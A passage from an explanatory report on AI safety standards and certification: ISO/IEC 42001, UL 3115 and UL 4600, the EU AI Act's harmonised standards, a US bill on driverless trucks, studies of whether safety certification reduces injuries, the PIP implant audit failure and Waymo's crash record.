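Even this would leave a large gap. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of not appearing in 100 million miles of recorded data. If there are 50 kinds of event this rare, about 18 will be missing, and the cars will encounter one of those 18 roughly every 5.5 million miles. If one encounter in ten killed someone, these events alone would cause a death every 55 million miles, compared with an average of about one every 92 million miles for American drivers.

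The second part is rigorous engineering. The developer follows ISO 26262 for the conventional software and avoids known mistakes in machine learning, such as training a network on its validation data. Following these practices doesn't prove that a car is safe, but Koopman and Wagner argue that trust in a car is hard to justify if its developers ignored them.

The third is feedback from driving on the road, using the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. The developer has to investigate near misses as well as crashes. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can find and fix many causes before anyone is hurt. A small pilot fleet limits the damage while the developer learns, but the developer must expect the pilot to be safe enough before starting it.

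The fourth is a strong safety culture, which keeps the developer from exploiting the other three. A developer may not set a low standard at launch on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs, or use the immaturity of machine-learning practice to excuse poor conventional software.

The proposal is realistic, since developers usually cannot afford conclusive proof before launch and would have to repeat it for every major update. But the public would share a risk that nobody can yet measure, and the proposal relies on a commitment that outsiders can hardly check. Waymo, for example, acted quickly on feedback, yet its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after two rounds of fixes.

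Koopman and Wagner conclude that the most important question is whether people trust self-driving cars at least as much as cars with human drivers. In TR 24028's terms, that is a test of trust rather than trustworthiness, and good advertising could help a developer pass it. The four parts are a better test because they require evidence.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the usual structure of a management-system standard to AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

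| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the management system covers and whose needs are relevant |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat risks, and assess effects on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation |
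| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, hold internal audits and have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and deal with their causes |

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. They include a way for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, measures for verifying and validating AI systems, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation works out which controls it needs to treat its risks, then checks the list for any it has missed.

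The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the organisation's controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a company that only uses AI bought from others might exclude some development controls. The statement is often more informative than the certificate because two certified companies can have different controls. However, companies don't have to publish it.

Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO or IEC. The certification body normally audits the organisation in two stages. In the first, auditors check the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for the second stage. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documented processes. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit before it expires.

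Three other documents support ISO/IEC 42001:

- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.
- ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations, including the competence of their auditors.

The guidance on impact assessment matters because the ISO/IEC committee on AI (JTC 1/SC 42) defines risk differently from the machinery standards. Its listed definition is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive. A missed sales target counts as a risk, and so does harm to a stranger if it affects one of the organisation's objectives, such as obeying the law or avoiding injuries. In an impact assessment, the organisation directly considers who could be harmed, including people who have never dealt with it.

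### Which AI developers have certificates

Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. Microsoft obtained one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and Google has one for services in Google Cloud.

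The scope matters because a company chooses which activities its management system covers. A certificate for an office assistant may not cover the research group that trains the underlying model. Amazon's certificate covers how it manages Bedrock, but other companies train many of the models Bedrock offers, and Amazon's auditors wouldn't normally have examined that training.

Amazon and Anthropic also received their first certificates before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. Their auditors had to meet the general rules for certifying management systems, but the specific requirements for AI audits weren't yet final. Certification bodies have been able to apply those requirements in surveillance and recertification audits since then.

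### How a certified company can release an unsafe model

Suppose a certified company develops a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what they should be. The company decides that at most 1 answer in 10,000 may recommend a dangerous dose. In its tests, the rate is 1 in 12,500.

The company writes an impact assessment, which correctly identifies elderly people and children as the groups most at risk. It adds a warning to each answer and sets up a process for handling complaints. The responsible manager reviews and accepts the remaining risk, as the standard requires, and the company releases the chatbot.

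If people ask it 5 million dosing questions a month, it will give about 400 dangerous answers. Most doctors would probably call that unsafe. But an auditor would find a policy, a risk assessment, test results within the company's limit, an impact assessment and a manager's approval. The company has followed its process, and the standard sets no maximum number of dangerous answers.

The company would breach the standard if it skipped the impact assessment, released the chatbot with an error rate above its own limit without following its process for such exceptions, or ignored its monitoring results. Its AI policy must also commit it to meeting applicable requirements. If the law treats the chatbot as a medical device, for instance, releasing it without the necessary approval would also be a problem under the standard.

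The process is still of some value in this example because it forces the company to write down its limit and makes a particular manager responsible for accepting the risk. A customer, regulator or court could later ask why the company thought 1 in 10,000 was acceptable. Without the process, the company might never have calculated the 400 dangerous answers. But the certificate doesn't show a buyer what the limit was.

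A company could also release an unsafe model because nobody found the danger. An auditor can check that the company looked for risks systematically and that competent people did the work. The auditor doesn't repeat the search, and may never query the model.

### What UL 3115 covers

UL 3115, UL Solutions' Outline of Investigation from October 2025, applies to the product itself, so it could in principle cover the chatbot's answers. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* divides the requirements into three pillars.

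| Pillar | Main topics |
|---|---|
| Technical | Robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, and safety functions that use AI |
| Ethical | Fairness and bias, privacy and data protection |
| Governance | Data collection and analysis, documentation and reporting, life-cycle management |

Human control and oversight come under both the ethical and the governance pillar, and transparency and explainability come under all three.

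UL 3115 has a very wide scope. UL Solutions' examples include heating controls, object recognition, fault detection in machinery, AI-based safety functions in circuit breakers, and customer-service applications built on large language models. The standard is meant to be used alongside the one for the specific type of product. Circuit breakers have such a standard, backed by decades of experience, but a customer-service chatbot may have none, so its assessment would depend more on UL 3115.

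The evaluation can have six stages:

1. UL Solutions and the customer agree on the scope, the intended use and the AI functions.
2. They establish which requirements apply.
3. UL Solutions assesses the product and its user interface, including any controls that let a person override the AI.
4. It reviews how the customer manages quality and risk.
5. It reviews the evidence on design and testing, including cybersecurity where relevant.
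6. It reports its findings, supports the customer in fixing problems and decides whether to certify.

A product that passes may carry the UL Mark. Its maker remains responsible for how it is designed and operated.

The first two stages largely determine what the certificate will mean. Suppose a retailer wants to certify a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. If the intended use is limited to deliveries, the evaluation may not cover other questions, such as whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. Customers will ask such questions anyway, so a good evaluation would include them as foreseeable misuse. UL Solutions' description of the service lists misuse among the risks of AI products, but it gives no pass marks, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers.

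Updates are another difficulty. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, says that a certificate shows that a product met the requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use. If the retailer rents its language model from another company, and that company replaces the model, the chatbot's behaviour may change even though the retailer hasn't touched its own software. Slone says this is why surveillance and recertification are essential.

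Some UL marks that mention AI don't concern safety. In 2022, LG received what UL Solutions' *LG Achieves Verification Mark for Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Reproducibility* (2022) describes as the first AI verification mark. It verified a marketing claim about the reproducibility of an algorithm in LG's products, but a reproducible algorithm can still be wrong every time. UL Solutions still verifies claims of this kind, along with claims about data privacy and model transparency, as a service separate from safety certification.

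### The first two certificates

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first UL 3115 certificates on 12 March. They went to Qcells, for a system that manages energy in data centres, and to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for its smart-building platform. These appear to be the only two that UL Solutions had announced by early December 2026.

The Qcells system uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and measurements from the data centre to plan energy use. The announcement calls both products "autonomous AI systems". But according to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells' Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*, operators review and approve the Qcells system's plans before they affect physical equipment. The system also records its reasons for each plan and what happened afterwards.

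This approval step makes the product much easier to certify. A bad plan cannot do damage until an operator approves it, so the evaluator can focus on whether the operator has the information, time and authority to reject it. The certificate is therefore weak evidence about how the same AI would perform if it could act alone. It also covers only one component, an optimisation agent, and not the whole energy management system. If operators approve hundreds of good plans in a row, they may stop reading them carefully, which would weaken the protection even if the certified component stayed the same.

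Omniconn's certificate covers a whole platform (version 4.0) that connects cooling, sensors, fire panels and other building systems. In one example from UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, the sunny side of an office building warms up faster than usual, and the platform recommends more cooling there. Staff can approve, change or decline the recommendation.

It is less clear how much the Omniconn platform can do without approval. According to the same case study, it coordinates fire and life-safety signals and starts automated operating procedures. UL Solutions assessed whether operators could intervene and override the AI "when needed", which may mean stopping an action already under way. Correcting a cooling setting late usually causes only some discomfort and wasted electricity, but correcting a fire signal late could lead to deaths. A buyer would need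 to know which actions require prior approval.

Omniconn reports that the evaluation also changed how the company works. Its teams already had safety practices, but the evaluation required them to document who decides on AI risks and how the company tells operators about the AI's limitations. The benefit is plausible, but the account comes from a satisfied customer in UL Solutions' publicity.

### Document review or testing

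In the interview of 14 May 2026, Slone said that UL Solutions was delivering its AI certification services "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submit documents that show how they built their systems. Later in the interview, he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions".

Besides documents, the Qcells case study lists tests that the customer performed and "stress testing activities, as defined within UL 3115". UL Solutions also attended demonstrations of the product, including how it behaved when something went wrong, and audited whether people followed the documented processes. The Omniconn case study mentions a "targeted technical examination" in addition to reviews of documents and processes.

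These accounts might be compatible if Slone meant only that UL Solutions doesn't test these products in its own laboratories. Qcells could have run the tests itself while UL Solutions watched or read the results. But watching a demonstration isn't document review, so his statement would still be inaccurate. UL Solutions may also have changed the service after the first two evaluations, since it certified Qcells two months before the interview. Neither the interview nor the case study resolves the discrepancy.

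The difference matters to a buyer because a maker that runs its own tests can choose faults it knows the product handles well. An evaluator who reads only the report may never learn about the others. Watching the tests gives better evidence, especially if the evaluator can ask for a fault the maker hasn't prepared for. The strongest evidence would come from an evaluator who chose the faults and ran the tests on the version being sold. UL's laboratory tests of coffee makers are closer to this.

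UL Solutions also sells AI advice and training to companies whose products it may certify. For several kinds of medical device sold in Europe, the company says it can't provide consultancy to its certification customers, and it has processes for managing conflicts of interest. Advice can make a product safer, but an evaluator may find it awkward to reject work that colleagues helped with. A buyer could ask whether the seller used both services.

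### What a buyer can conclude

Suppose the manager of a data centre is choosing between energy systems, and the sellers hold different certificates.

| Certificate | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The seller has a working process for managing AI within the stated scope | How well this product performs, and how much risk the seller accepts |
| UL 3115 | UL Solutions judged that a specific version met its criteria for a specific use | Who ran which tests, how often the product fails, and whether later versions are as good |
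| UL marketing claim verification | A specific claim, such as reproducibility, is accurate | Whether the product is safe |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more useful for a long relationship, in which the seller must update the product many times and respond to problems. The UL 3115 certificate gives more information about the product the manager would install now. A seller with both has answered more of the manager's questions, but neither certificate gives an error rate.

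The manager needs that rate to decide how carefully operators should check each plan. To estimate it, the data centre could run the system for a few months without carrying out its plans and have experienced staff judge each one. If they judged 6 of 300 plans to be bad, the estimate would be 2%. At that rate, the operators in the earlier example should keep checking every plan, whatever certificates the seller holds.

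## Who writes the standards, and what gives them force?

ISO and UL can't force anyone to follow a standard. A data centre may refuse to buy an uncertified product, but if no customer asks for a certificate, the seller can ignore the standard. A standard becomes binding only when a body with power over the seller, such as a legislature, regulator or court, relies on it.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

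A standard gains legal force most directly when a law refers to it. If a city's electrical code requires installers to use equipment that meets a UL standard, meeting that standard becomes a legal duty in the city. American federal regulations can also refer to standards, but normally to one dated edition, so a newer edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. ULSE, in turn, has a policy that its standards don't conflict with federal regulations or recognised installation codes, so that local inspectors can rely on them. If a committee approves a change that creates a conflict, opponents can appeal.

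Workplace rules can make certification compulsory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, generally accepts electrical equipment only if a laboratory it recognises has certified it. OSHA recognises about twenty laboratories, including UL Solutions. A warehouse must therefore normally use robot chargers that one of these laboratories has certified, although there are exceptions, such as for custom-made equipment. The rule doesn't cover an AI agent that administers servers, because the agent is only software.

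Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more, when equipment has no certification mark. Fire insurers paid for UL's early tests in the 1890s, which is why "Underwriters" was in its name. They could learn which wiring was dangerous from the many buildings that had burned. Insurers of AI agents have far fewer past claims to check whether a certificate predicts losses.

A customer can also write a standard into a contract, and a supplier that ignores the standard is in breach even if no law mentions it. The federal government is the largest customer in the United States, and since 1996 the law has required its agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, in both purchasing and regulation, instead of writing their own.

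Courts may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following it helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast because neither had a working radio to receive the forecast. A federal appeals court held the owners liable in 1932, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device. By the same logic, a robotaxi company that followed UL 4600 could still lose in court if both the standard and its cars lacked an obvious precaution.

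### The European presumption of conformity

The EU uses standards more systematically. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A European standards body writes these at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but following them makes it easier for a company to show that its product complies with the Act. For example, the Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If the software meets a harmonised standard on accuracy, the authorities must presume that it meets the Act's accuracy requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The company may use a different method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. For some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, the maker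 may assess its own product only if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must be involved in the assessment.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing these standards. It adopts international texts where they fit the Act and otherwise writes new ones. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

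| Part of the AI Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard on quality management | CEN and CENELEC published it in October 2026 |
| Other standards for high-risk systems | Still in development |
| Standards for general-purpose models | The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
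| Rules for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |

A harmonised standard gives the presumption only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which is a separate step from publication by CEN and CENELEC. It isn't clear that the Commission has done this for the October standard. Even if it has, the presumption would cover only the requirements the standard addresses. The recruitment company could rely on the presumption for its quality management system, but would still have to prove that its rankings were accurate.

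For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the European Commission points developers to a code of practice. It presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't give the recruitment company a presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act. The distinction matters because the ISO/IEC committee on AI defines risk in terms of effects on objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

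The Act also requires a quality system for the regulated product itself. This system must include procedures for monitoring the product after it is sold and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An ISO/IEC 42001 system may have similar procedures, so the company can probably reuse much of the work, but it has to check each procedure against the Act.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's amendments are mostly cosmetic and merely buy time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that late standards did not cause. A supporter of the delay could answer that companies can't prepare properly while the detailed rules are missing. Both can be right, and the extra 16 months for recruitment software will help only if JTC 21 finishes early enough for companies to change their products before December 2027.

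### A safety case for driverless trucks

In the United States, the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would make a safety case a federal requirement for self-driving trucks and buses. The bill is mainly a five-year, $580 billion plan for funding roads and other transport. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated commercial vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

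According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the manufacturer would have to argue in a safety case, with evidence, that its vehicle provides "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one. The safety case would describe the hardware and software, the operating domain, the engineering methods and a cybersecurity plan. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous cargo would still need a human operator, regardless of the safety case. The bill would cover vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, among others, but not most robotaxis, including Waymo's.

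A safety case leaves much more to judgment than ordinary federal vehicle standards, which set specific requirements that anyone can test, such as a maximum stopping distance. The manufacturer would certify its own vehicle, and Sidley says it is uncertain how regulators would decide whether a safety case was adequate. An 18-member committee from industry, labour, insurance and other groups would recommend further rules.

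UL 4600, which ULSE promotes for this purpose, offers a suitable structure, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, while the bill would require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a human-driven one. A truck maker could therefore conform to UL 4600 and still fail the federal test. The bill also may not require UL 4600. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section* describes the safety-case requirement without naming any private standard.

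The committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, but the full House hasn't passed it, despite the title that Peters and colleagues chose. Davis (2026) reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that by early November the House had neither debated nor voted on the bill, and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January. Davis writes for an advocacy group that opposes the bill. He also reports that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee next year, wants to use it as the starting point for a new bill. Meanwhile, Congress has extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December, according to Obando (2026) in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*.

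A bill that hasn't passed lapses at the end of a Congress, so somebody would have to reintroduce the safety-case requirement. If Congress enacted the same text in mid-2027, the standard would be due in mid-2029.

Federal work on software agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so agent developers would have to follow what it produces only if one of the routes described above, such as a purchasing rule or a contract, required it.

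### Who sits on the committees

According to ULSE, the UL 4600 committee has nearly 40 voting members, who come from carmakers and their suppliers, insurers, research, consumer groups and government agencies. ULSE appoints the chair of each committee, usually a non-voting member of its staff. The chair selects the members and assigns each to an interest category. Applicants can appeal both decisions.

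A company normally gets one vote, but if one division makes a finished product and another makes a component for it, each can have a vote, and the two votes count in different categories. Consultants must disclose who pays for their participation. If a client hires an independent consultant to argue a particular point, the consultant has to abstain on it.

At ISO, IEC and JTC 21, the experts' employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These figures give a fair idea of who can afford to attend, though they don't show who wrote which clause.

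### Does industry write its own rules?

Critics argue that companies use these committees to write rules that suit them. ULSE's limits on each interest category's share of seats offer some protection against this. On a committee of 40, a proposal needs 27 votes to pass if everyone votes. Manufacturers may hold at most half of the seats, so their 20 votes can't pass a proposal alone, but they can block one, which takes only 14 votes. At ULSE's target of no more than a third, manufacturers would have at most 13 seats, one too few to block a proposal alone.

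However, the limits apply to each category separately, so businesses can still decide most votes on a committee that satisfies every rule on balance. Manufacturers and their suppliers could have 13 seats each, or 26 votes together, one short of the number needed to pass a proposal when every member votes. But a ballot is valid once 21 members return it, and 14 of them can then approve a proposal.

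Defenders of the system reply that the people who build self-driving trucks know most about how they fail, and that outsiders might write requirements nobody can meet or test. Companies also disagree with one another. A maker of laser scanners and a carmaker that uses only cameras have opposite interests in a rule on sensors. To help others take part, ULSE may pay for consumers, academics and officials to attend meetings. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in European standards work, but these groups cannot vote on the final text.

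The reply is convincing for technical questions, such as how to measure a stopping distance. It is much weaker when a committee has to decide how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, because engineers have no special authority on that question. In the EU, elected governments and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can refuse to cite it. These are real checks, but using them further delays standards that are already late.

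### Is consensus too slow for AI?

The first AI Act standard was published 41 months after the Commission requested it, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 took about 32 months. Developers may replace a language model several times while a committee is still discussing the first draft, so a standard that describes a particular kind of model is likely to be out of date when it appears.

Committees sometimes reach consensus relatively quickly. The first edition of UL 4600 came out within two years of the talk that led to it. Some requirements also stay relevant as technology changes. An emergency stop and the withdrawal of an agent's credentials both have to work whatever software is running. Committees can therefore make standards less likely to become outdated by specifying what a system must do and leaving out how its model works. ULSE also lets anyone propose a change to most of its standards at any time.

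ULSE can publish a provisional standard for a limited period if the standard may improve the protection of life, no alternative is in use or available, and there is a well-established need to act quickly. A standard for home robots that could crush a child's fingers might qualify, but one for coding agents that delete databases probably wouldn't, because the first condition concerns life rather than property.

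In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote and go to publication if national bodies approved them at the enquiry stage. This saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

Laws can also be slow, and they are often harder to change. Federal rules require a truck driver who stops on a highway to put warning devices on the road, which a truck without a driver can't do. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, applied for a waiver, and the Biden administration refused. Aurora later obtained one, but according to Reason (2026), it applies to no other company and needs renewal every three months. The BUILD America 250 Act would have let every truck use warning lights on its cab instead.

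### Paying to read the rules

ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for PAS 8800, which is trivial for a carmaker but matters more to a small supplier, particularly because standards refer to one another. An integrator who follows the new robot standard, for example, also needs the superseded 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The price is hardest to defend when the buyer is outside the industry. A rejected job applicant may have to buy a standard to find out what the law required of the hiring software.

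Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their staff and meetings. If the texts were free, the money would have to come from governments or higher member fees, and higher fees could leave even more seats to large companies. But free access and sales can coexist to some extent. ULSE lets registered users read its standards online for free and sells downloadable copies.

Courts have moved towards allowing public access to standards that have legal force. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two non-profit groups for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. It held that such standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing. One of the groups, Public.Resource.Org, had won a similar case in Washington in 2023. A federal appeals court allowed it to post standards that the government had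 incorporated into law, because its purpose wasn't commercial. Neither ruling covers standards that bind a company only through a contract.

The discussions behind a standard are harder to access than its text. ULSE opens its committee meetings to people materially affected by a proposal, but they must ask permission in advance, and smaller task groups may meet in private. Nobody may record a meeting word for word without the chair's approval. Confidentiality lets an engineer admit that a competitor's proposal is better, but it also makes it hard to find out why a committee weakened a requirement.

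### When the certifier writes the criteria

UL Solutions wrote UL 3115 alone, which avoided the delays of consensus. It announced the first certificates under the standard less than five months after publishing it. A company that has to launch a product this year can't wait for a committee that may finish in 2029. Scanlon, the chief executive of UL Solutions, told Brady that customers were "clamoring" for a standard whether or not governments regulated AI.

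UL Solutions also earns money from the certificates and consults the customers who buy them. If the criteria are too strict, few products pass and few companies apply. But UL Solutions also has a strong reason not to make them too lenient, because the mark would lose its value, and a scandal over an AI product could damage a mark that goes on billions of other products. Concern for reputation is a slow safeguard, though, when buyers can't tell a weak evaluation from a strong one, and a failure may take years to appear. Accreditation doesn't fully solve this, because accreditors don't check whether a certifier's criteria are strict enough.

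UL 3115 is an outline written by one company, not a voluntary consensus standard, so the law that steers federal agencies towards such standards gives them no reason to adopt it. It probably wouldn't qualify under OSHA's certification rule either, which normally relies on standards whose developers have considered the views of users, consumers and government as well as industry. For now, UL 3115 gets its force mainly from customers who ask for it.

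Scanlon described an outline of investigation as a precursor, so the obvious next step is to turn UL 3115 into a standard. Anyone can ask ULSE to develop a new standard, though ULSE may refuse. A committee could use the criteria in UL 3115 as a first draft, and UL Solutions would have one vote among many. Companies could use the outline in the meantime, and real evaluations would give the committee evidence about which requirements helped find problems.

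## Does conforming to a safety standard make anyone safer?

To find out whether a standard protects people, researchers have to look at accident records, because an evaluation can find problems in a product without preventing any injuries. They have done this mostly for management-system standards in ordinary workplaces, where many employers hold certificates and governments collect injury figures.

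### Safer firms, or firms made safer

Certified companies could have fewer injuries than others because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection, or because earning and keeping the certificate prevents accidents. A buyer who wants a careful supplier benefits either way. A government that makes certification compulsory benefits only if certification itself prevents accidents, because a certificate that every company must have no longer identifies the careful ones.

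*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also much less likely to go out of business. ISO 9001 is mainly about consistent quality, so a small effect on injuries isn't surprising.

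OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001 and the basis for it, is a better test because it is a standard for managing health and safety at work. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual American workplaces. They found a clear selection effect, in that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

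Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek certification, so Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimated a 20% reduction in injury and illness cases, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. For example, if both groups started with 4 cases per 100 workers and the uncertified group fell to 3.75, a 20% reduction would mean that the certified group fell to 3. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, though. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and prevent accidents in other ways.

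Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, reached a different result in Denmark. They compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 similar workplaces that didn't, using accident records from 2010 to 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, so the gap had barely changed. The adopters may have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case certification did some good before the period the study measured.

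A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the two periods as independent, puts the change in severe accidents after certification in Denmark between an 18% fall and an 18% rise. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a 20% reduction looks unlikely. It isn't clear why the American result was better. The Danish study's focus on severe accidents can't be the whole explanation, because it also found no fall in reportable accidents of all kinds.

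Other studies are also divided. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety improved at 211 listed American manufacturers after certification, especially where operations were complex and closely linked. Li found that adding certification by outside auditors to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, had no statistically significant effect on accidents at participating plants between 1995 and 2010.

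The evidence for selection is therefore fairly good, while certification itself could reduce injuries by anything from zero to about a fifth. All these studies concern standards for how a company is run. For machines, there is better evidence about particular protective measures. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, particularly when workplaces don't have to decide whether to use them. This supports the order of measures in ISO 12100, which puts design changes and guards before warnings, although a manufacturer could fit the same guards without following the standard.

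### What the auditors of PIP implants missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with an industrial-grade silicone gel that it hadn't declared. More than 400,000 women are thought to have received the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013). TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had certified that the implants conformed to European safety rules.

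The auditors examined PIP's procedures and documents. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says PIP gave the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions, all based on the approved gel, and hid any evidence of other materials. It also says TÜV Rheinland's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. According to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*, TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that it had done a great deal of this verification.

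The auditors missed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices for the year show only 10 tonnes from the approved supplier, most of the gel must have come from somewhere else, however convincing the batch records are.

A French appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed this discrepancy, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). But the European rules of the time did not generally require an auditor to make surprise visits, examine the implants or look at business records. An auditor had to do more only if there was evidence that a product might not comply, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*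 (2017). In May 2023, France's highest court overturned, in whole or in part, several conflicting appeal judgments from 2021 and sent the case to another appeal court. In the separate criminal case, the courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud.

The French health products agency, AFSSAPS, didn't catch the fraud for years either. It inspected PIP in June 2001 and not again until March 2010, according to its *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2020). In between, it relied on TÜV Rheinland's audits and on reports of problems from doctors and the manufacturer. Health professionals reported 6 ruptures in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. A surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly and got no reply. Inspectors returned in response to the rising reports and a tip-off, and they uncovered the fraud in a three-day visit.

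AFSSAPS doubted that an earlier surprise inspection would have worked, because the fraud was so elaborate. But it recommended more surprise inspections and wanted inspectors to compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes.

PIP's deliberate deception shows that a manufacturer can mislead auditors for years if they rely on documents it has prepared, though one case can't show how often certification fails. An auditor of an AI product could make a similar independent check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model in the test reports with one taken from the model customers are using.

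### Waymo's crash record

For self-driving cars, the best outcome data come from Waymo. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have been in about 1,020.

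The count for Waymo's cars comes from the crash reports the company must file with NHTSA. It includes every crash in which someone was reportedly hurt, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because human crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

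This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, without any such adjustment.

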